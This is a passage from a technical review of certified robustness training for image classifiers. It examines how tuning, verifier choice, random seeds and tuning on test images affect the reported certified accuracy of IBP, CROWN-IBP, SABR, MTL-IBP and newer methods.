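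Many methods use the recipe, but their developers have not necessarily retested each part. AD-CERT builds on the *CTBENCH* code and keeps most of its settings. Neither paper repeats the 2021 ablation, so it is unclear whether the initialization and penalties still help when the loss also contains an adversarial part. They could matter less there because the IBP loss often has a small weight. AD-CERT raises this weight gradually along with the radius, to a final value on CIFAR-10 of 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

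Other recent methods use interval bounds in new places. CC-Dist, introduced in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), also trains a student network with an adversarially trained teacher, but compares the two networks' features, the values just before the last layer. It computes an interval for each of the student's features and blends both ends with the feature's value on an attacked image. It then penalizes whichever blended end is farther from the teacher's value. If the intervals explode in the hidden layers, they distort this loss as well as the certified one. The AD-CERT paper trained both methods in the *CTBENCH* pipeline at 8/255, and CC-Dist reached 34.55% against 35.60% for AD-CERT.

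The recipe has not solved the problem of inactive neurons. Mao and colleagues measured the share of neurons that clean images activate and found that IBP still has difficulty keeping enough of them active, even with the 2021 improvements. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods they tested could activate more neurons at the larger radius. They suggest that a better ramp-up phase might help.

Certified accuracy at 8/255 has also barely improved since 2021. AD-CERT's 35.84% is the highest figure its paper lists for a ReLU network, less than one percentage point above the best 2021 run. Clean accuracy improved more, from 48.94% to 53.69%. At 2/255, certified accuracy rose much more, from 52.85% to 65.08%, mainly through losses that mix interval bounds with attacks and through complete verifiers.

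SortNet has the highest certified accuracy in that paper's comparison at 8/255, at 40.39%. It is built from distance functions instead of ReLU layers, so that no output can change by more than the largest change to any input. This design limits the growth of perturbations, which the 2021 recipe tries to do through training. But at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet reaches only 56.94%, about eight points less than AD-CERT.

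## How much reported certified accuracy depends on tuning

Published certified accuracies for the same training method can differ by several percentage points. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 53.97% in Zhang and colleagues' paper, 57.11% in *CTBENCH* and 60.94% in the 2026 study by Kaulen and colleagues. This seven-point rise is larger than the 3.9 points that all the 2021 remedies together added to plain IBP at 8/255. A new method that beats an old one by a point or two may therefore do so because of better settings.

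### SABR and MTL-IBP

Most of the dispute concerns two methods that combine interval bounds with attacks. Müller, Eckert and colleagues introduced SABR in *Certified Training* (2022). It computes the certified loss on a smaller box of half-width λε, which lies inside the full box and as close as possible to a point that an attack has found. MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, minimizes

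(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × certified loss.

Both methods become adversarial training when their setting, λ or α, is 0, and plain IBP training when it is 1. In the two-neuron example at radius 0.2, the worst attack gives a loss of 0.55 and the certified loss is 0.74, so the training loss for MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.74 ≈ 0.57.

Below 1, neither loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust, and any guarantee has to come from the verifier run after training.

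### One code base for every method

Papers on certified training usually copy their baselines' results from earlier papers, even when the verifier or its time limit was different. Mao and colleagues built *CTBENCH* to remove these differences. They corrected the handling of batch normalization statistics, then trained six certified methods with the same network and the same number of epochs on each test, and evaluated them with the same verifier.

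They also found that networks trained with published settings often overfitted, so they raised the L1 penalty on the weights until training and test performance roughly matched. They tuned the weight of the clean loss (κ) between 0 and 0.3. For a test radius of 2/255, they also tuned the training radius between 1 and 1.5 times the test radius.

Certified accuracy rose above the published figure in 26 of the 30 combinations of method and test. The older methods often gained more, which reduced the newer methods' lead. The next table gives MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in percentage points of certified accuracy.

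| Test setting | Lead in the original papers | Lead in *CTBENCH* |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

The lead almost vanished at the large radii, but most of it remained at the small radii, so mixing in attacks still helps there even compared with better baselines.

The L1 penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. For IBP, it raised certified accuracy from 55.45% to 55.99% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 19.04% to 19.82% on TinyImageNet. The best weight at 2/255 was 0.000001, and a weight five times as large lowered the result to 54.11%. At 8/255, even the smallest weight tested lowered certified accuracy by almost one percentage point.

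### How much of the gain comes from the verifier

Mao and colleagues certified their CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation radius of 2/255 with two incomplete verifiers and one complete verifier, MN-BaB. They used the same networks each time, so any difference in certified accuracy comes from the verifier.

| Training method | IBP bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
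| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The ranking of training methods reverses when the verifier changes. IBP training is best if IBP also does the verification, and MTL-IBP is best with MN-BaB, a complete verifier. The MN-BaB results are therefore a poor basis for choosing a training method when certificates are needed quickly, without spending minutes on a hard image.

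The table also shows that much of plain IBP's apparent progress comes from the change of verifier. The 2021 result at 2/255 was 52.85%, computed with IBP's own bounds. The newer network reaches 54.22% with those bounds, so training accounts for 1.4 points of the 3.1-point rise and the verifier for the other 1.8. Even 1.4 points probably overstates the gain from training. Over three random seeds, the newer training averaged 55.32%, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Subtracting the verifier's 1.8 points leaves an average of about 53.6%, only 0.7 points above the 2021 result.

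CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy also rises by 3.1 points, of which 2.25 come from the complete verifier. The remaining 0.9 points do not measure tuning either, because the original network had a different architecture and lacked full normalization.

Different complete verifiers produce nearly the same results. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, the verifier used in the MTL-IBP paper, and the two verifiers' results differed on 15 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 and on nine at 8/255. Switching between them can therefore change certified accuracy by at most 0.15 percentage points, less than the usual variation between training runs.

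### Searching for the whole trade-off

Most methods can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a result also depends on the balance its developers chose between them. Mao and colleagues tuned mainly for certified accuracy. For SABR at 2/255, this raised certified accuracy by 0.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points, which is an improvement only for someone who values certified accuracy more.

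Kaulen and colleagues instead compare *Pareto fronts*. A configuration belongs to a method's front if no other configuration matches it on both accuracies and beats it on at least one. To find each front, they used Bayesian optimization:

1. Train ten randomly chosen configurations and measure both accuracies.
2. Fit a statistical model to each accuracy. For any untried configuration, the model gives a prediction and an estimate of its uncertainty.
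3. Train the configuration that should enlarge the front most, update the models and repeat until 100 configurations have run.
4. Do the whole search with three random seeds and merge the three fronts.

This gives 300 training runs per method and test. The search varies the warm-up, ramp-up, κ, penalty weight, training radius, L1 penalty, optimizer and learning rate together, along with each method's own settings. It also requires minimum accuracies, such as 60% clean and 40% certified at 2/255, to avoid wasting runs on networks too inaccurate to use.

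Complete verification of every trained network would take too long, so the search uses certified accuracy from fast incomplete verifiers. A complete verifier then checks only the configurations on the resulting front. Even so, for the four methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search took about 880 GPU-hours and complete verification took about 3,900.

How well the fast verifiers' rankings match the complete verifier's varies by method. Among IBP configurations on the front at 8/255, the rankings were identical. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation was only 0.33. This low correlation is unsurprising because incomplete verifiers can certify few images in such networks, but it means the search may have missed better MTL-IBP configurations.

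### Original, benchmark and retuned results

The next table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. The original figures are those Mao and colleagues list from earlier papers. Kaulen and colleagues selected one or two configurations of each method to compare with earlier work, and the last column shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Test setting | Method | Original | *CTBENCH* | 2026 search |
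|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 97.67% / 93.10% | 98.54% / 93.80% | 98.52% / 94.00% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CROWN-IBP | 98.18% / 92.98% | 98.48% / 93.90% | 97.94% / 93.25% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 98.75% / 93.40% | 98.66% / 93.68% | 98.75% / 93.55% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | MTL-IBP | 98.80% / 93.62% | 98.74% / 93.90% | 98.66% / 93.73% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
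| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29% / 33.38% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
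| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.38% / 35.13% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92% / 17.87% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 25.62% / 17.93% | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 30.58% / 20.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
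| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

On MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tuning barely changes certified accuracy, except for CROWN-IBP, which rises to within a point of the other methods at 8/255. Clean accuracy at 8/255 improves over the benchmark by 2.5 points for IBP and 4.2 for CROWN-IBP.

All four methods contribute to the combined front at 8/255. The configurations with the highest clean accuracy come from IBP and CROWN-IBP. For example, at a certified accuracy of about 28.5%, the best IBP network has 62.20% clean accuracy and the nearest SABR network has 59.12%. SABR and MTL-IBP are better when certified accuracy is the priority. MTL-IBP's front extends to 35.74% certified accuracy, with 51.87% clean accuracy.

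The methods also tend to certify the same images. In *CTBENCH*, all six certified methods succeeded on 2,268 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 and all six failed on 5,206. If their failures had been independent, the expected numbers would have been 18 and 766. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the images or from something all six methods share, such as the network and the interval bounds.

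Tuning matters much more at the small radii. The largest change is for SABR on TinyImageNet, which gains ten percentage points of clean accuracy and almost eight of certified accuracy over the benchmark. Most of this gain probably comes from λ, the ratio of the box size to the full radius, which was 0.4 in the benchmark and 0.001 to 0.002 in the retuned networks. Mao and colleagues had mostly kept the published value of λ and searched only upward from it, so their search could not have found these networks. For MTL-IBP on the same dataset, they tried α from 0.01 to 0.05, and the later search chose 0.001.

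Even 300 runs don't guarantee a fair test, because the result also depends on the search ranges. Kaulen and colleagues limited λ to at most 0.5, although the best value in the benchmark at 8/255 was 0.7. Their SABR configuration with the highest certified accuracy in the table used λ = 0.5, the upper limit, and did not reach the benchmark's certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, α and λ ended up at the bottom of their ranges, so smaller values might do better.

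### Two tuned configurations

The next table compares the 2021 recipe with two tuned IBP configurations for CIFAR-10. The total number of epochs was fixed in advance at 260 for 8/255 and 160 for 2/255.

| Setting | 2021 recipe, 8/255 | Range searched | Tuned IBP, 8/255 | Tuned IBP, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 48.94% | – | 50.98% | 71.40% |
| Certified accuracy | 34.97% | – | 35.35% | 55.54% |
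| Warm-up + ramp-up + full radius | 1+80+79 | Warm-up 0–5; ramp-up from 10 to 75% of all epochs | 4+163+93 | 3+67+90 |
| κ, start to end | 0 to 0 | 0–1 | 0.71 to 0.46 | 0.77 to 0.51 |
| Training radius ÷ test radius | 1 | 1–2 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Penalty weight λ₀ | 0.5 | 0–1 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Optimizer | Adam | Adam, AdamW, RAdam | AdamW | RAdam |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00001–0.1 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
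| Learning-rate decay | × 0.2 at epochs 120 and 140 | Two decays after ramp-up | × 0.065 at epochs 215 and 233 | × 0.031 at epochs 106 and 143 |
| Batch size | 128 | Fixed at 512 | 512 | 512 |

Copying κ from the published configurations requires care, because the numbers printed as "End κ" appear to be fractions of the initial κ. The search tuned the final κ as such a fraction and did not allow it to exceed the initial κ, yet some of the printed numbers are larger than the initial κ beside them. The final values above are therefore products of the two printed numbers, such as 0.711 × 0.641 = 0.46.

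### Which settings mattered

Kaulen and colleagues ranked the settings by estimating how much of the variation in predicted accuracy each one accounts for. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, κ, the weight on the clean loss, was among the most important settings in every test. Shi and colleagues had dropped the clean loss, which the 2026 study concludes was a mistake.

This does not necessarily contradict Mao and colleagues' finding that plain IBP did best with no clean loss in every test, because they were looking for the highest certified accuracy and tried κ only up to 0.3. At 2/255, the retuned IBP network with the highest certified accuracy was trained with κ falling from 0.26 to 0.18. Its certified accuracy is 55.99%, the same as the benchmark's, and its clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher. The clean loss seems to improve clean accuracy with little effect on IBP's best certified accuracy.

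A larger training radius has the opposite effect, lowering clean accuracy and raising certified accuracy. Two IBP configurations for 8/255 have almost the same κ, which falls from about 0.7 to about 0.5. The one trained at the test radius reaches 56.87% clean and 32.83% certified accuracy, and the one trained at 1.47 times that radius reaches 50.98% and 35.35%. Their other settings differ too, but the importance analysis also identifies the training radius as a strong influence. Earlier studies had found little benefit from a 10% larger radius on CIFAR-10. A larger increase may be useful only when substantial weight on the clean loss makes the training task easier.

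For CROWN-IBP, the final weight on the tighter bounds (β) strongly affected certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. It was 1 in the best configurations for 2/255 and close to zero in those for 8/255, which supports Zhang and colleagues' original choices at both radii. For SABR and MTL-IBP, λ and α mattered most, followed by the attack settings and the training radius.

A smaller search can work for MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues kept the published settings except α, for which they tried 20 values. At 8/255, this did about as well as their full search when they compared the two with an incomplete verifier. At 2/255, the full search could do better. The smaller search depends on someone having already found good values for the other settings.

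#### The penalties on loose bounds and inactive neurons

The penalty weight λ₀ is the only part of the 2021 remedies that the search could remove. Its best value varied widely. On TinyImageNet, the CROWN-IBP configuration with the highest certified accuracy used 0.09, compared with 0.2 in the benchmark. SABR used weights between 0.43 and 0.82 on the same dataset.

Two of the published configurations set the penalty weight λ₀ to zero: a CROWN-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (79.49% clean and 54.13% certified accuracy) and an IBP network for TinyImageNet (34.24% clean and 20.79% certified). Both give the clean loss more than 90% of the total weight throughout training, so there may be less pressure to switch neurons off and less need for the penalty. This is a guess, since testing it would require a run that changes only λ₀.

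#### Longer phases or larger batches?

Kaulen and colleagues report that IBP benefits from longer warm-up and ramp-up phases than earlier work used. At 8/255, the three IBP configurations they publish have ramps of 129 to 163 epochs, compared with 80 in the 2021 recipe and 120 in the benchmark. At 2/255, the ramps last 67 to 89 epochs, so some are shorter than the usual 80.

The studies' different batch sizes complicate the comparison further. An epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 98 optimizer steps with the 2026 study's batches of 512 and 391 with the 2021 study's batches of 128. The four warm-up epochs in the 2026 study therefore contain 392 steps, one more than the single warm-up epoch in the 2021 study. The 2026 ramp of 163 epochs contains about 16,000 steps, half as many as the 2021 ramp. Longer phases may appear better partly because they make up for the fewer steps per epoch that larger batches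 give, so four warm-up epochs may not be better than one when training with batches of 128.

Even measured in epochs, longer ramps did not help in every setting. SABR's best ramps lasted 104 to 108 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but only 25 to 44 epochs on TinyImageNet, where the benchmark had used 80.

### What changed besides the tuning

The 2026 results come from a different code base, in which Kaulen and colleagues retrained several older configurations besides the 2021 recipe at 8/255. At 2/255, IBP reached 53.21% certified accuracy with an incomplete verifier, compared with the published 52.85%. At 8/255, MTL-IBP reached 32.33% instead of 34.64%, although its clean accuracy was a point higher. The new code did not give these older configurations an advantage at 8/255, so it is unlikely to explain the gains from retuning.

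Tuning explains at most part of CROWN-IBP's rise from 57.11% to 60.94% at 2/255. The benchmark used loss fusion to save time, whereas the 2026 study omitted it on CIFAR-10 because results were generally better without it. Shi and colleagues reached 56.39% without loss fusion in 2021. If a complete verifier added about two points to that, as it did for the benchmark's network, the result would be near 58.6%. This rough estimate leaves about 2.3 of the 3.8 points to be explained by tuning and all other differences.

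Earlier work on certified training relied on the Adam optimizer, but only three of the 24 published CIFAR-10 configurations from the 2026 search use it. The others use AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, or RAdam, which limits the size of the early steps. RAdam could change how quickly training moves away from the small weights of IBP initialization, but the study does not test this.

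By contrast, every run used the same IBP initialization and batch normalization, so the search cannot show how much certified accuracy depends on either.

Differences in architecture also affect older comparisons. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, the IBP baseline's certified accuracy at 2/255 is 56.18%, higher than in any column of the table above, because it comes from a network twice as wide. MTL-IBP leads that baseline by 7.1 points and the 2021 figure by 10.4 points. The paper collects the best published result for each method on any architecture, which makes it a useful summary of the field but not a controlled comparison.

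### Lucky runs and tuning on the test set

Changing only the random seed can change a result by several tenths of a point. Kaulen and colleagues trained each method with three seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, and they treat only differences above 0.5 as significant. That threshold is fairly low, because the difference between two results that each have a standard deviation of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.7.

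At 8/255, this removes most differences between methods. In *CTBENCH*, five of the six methods average between 34.89% and 35.32% over three seeds, with standard deviations from 0.18 to 0.62. IBP averages 34.99%, 0.6 points above the 2021 average, and the complete verifier and longer schedule could easily account for that difference.

Luck matters more in a large search, because the search keeps the best results. Suppose ten configurations are equally good and their results vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On average, the best of the ten will look almost 0.5 points better than it is. The 2026 search trained each configuration only once before deciding whether it belonged on the front. When the researchers retrained the selected configurations for 2/255 with three seeds, some were worse than others on both accuracies.

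Researchers usually keep tuning from inflating their results by choosing settings on one set of images and reporting results on another, but most work on certified training has not done this. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned MTL-IBP on the evaluation images to match what seemed to be standard practice. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments for comparability, although they call the practice clearly problematic.

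They then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches, tuning on a held-out fifth of the training images. At 2/255, every resulting front was strictly worse on the test images than the front tuned directly on them. At 8/255, the same was true most of the time. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods generalize.

The direction of this result is convincing, but its size is harder to interpret. Setting aside 10,000 images for tuning leaves 40,000 for training, so if the final networks were not retrained on all 50,000, part of the gap comes from having less training data. Retraining each chosen configuration on the full training set, with several seeds, before testing it once would give a clean estimate.

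### Newer methods against retuned baselines

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that its method, AD-CERT, achieves the best certified accuracy of any ReLU network in every test, mostly by comparison with the results in *CTBENCH*. The retuned baselines have already made that comparison outdated on TinyImageNet.

| Method and source of the result | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
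|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, *CTBENCH* | 35.97% | 27.73% |
| AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| SABR, 2026 search | 40.61% | 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 search | 39.75% | 30.67% |

The retuned SABR network has higher clean and certified accuracy than AD-CERT. The retuned MTL-IBP network has 2.5 points more certified accuracy than AD-CERT and nearly the same clean accuracy. However, AD-CERT was not tuned with the same kind of search and might also improve with one.

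On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT still outperforms retuned MTL-IBP, but by small margins. At 2/255, it reaches 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy, compared with 79.10% and 64.61% for the best retuned MTL-IBP network. At 8/255, its certified accuracy is 35.84%, 0.1 points above that of retuned MTL-IBP, and its clean accuracy is 1.8 points higher.

The same paper also shows how hard it is to rerun a competing method fairly. CC-Dist, the other method that learns from an adversarially trained teacher, had a published certified accuracy of 64.60% at 2/255. In the AD-CERT experiments, with a different teacher and AD-CERT's settings, it reached only 59.80%. This 4.8-point drop is ten times AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist's published result. On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist fell from 27.88% to 23.57%. According to the paper, more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap.
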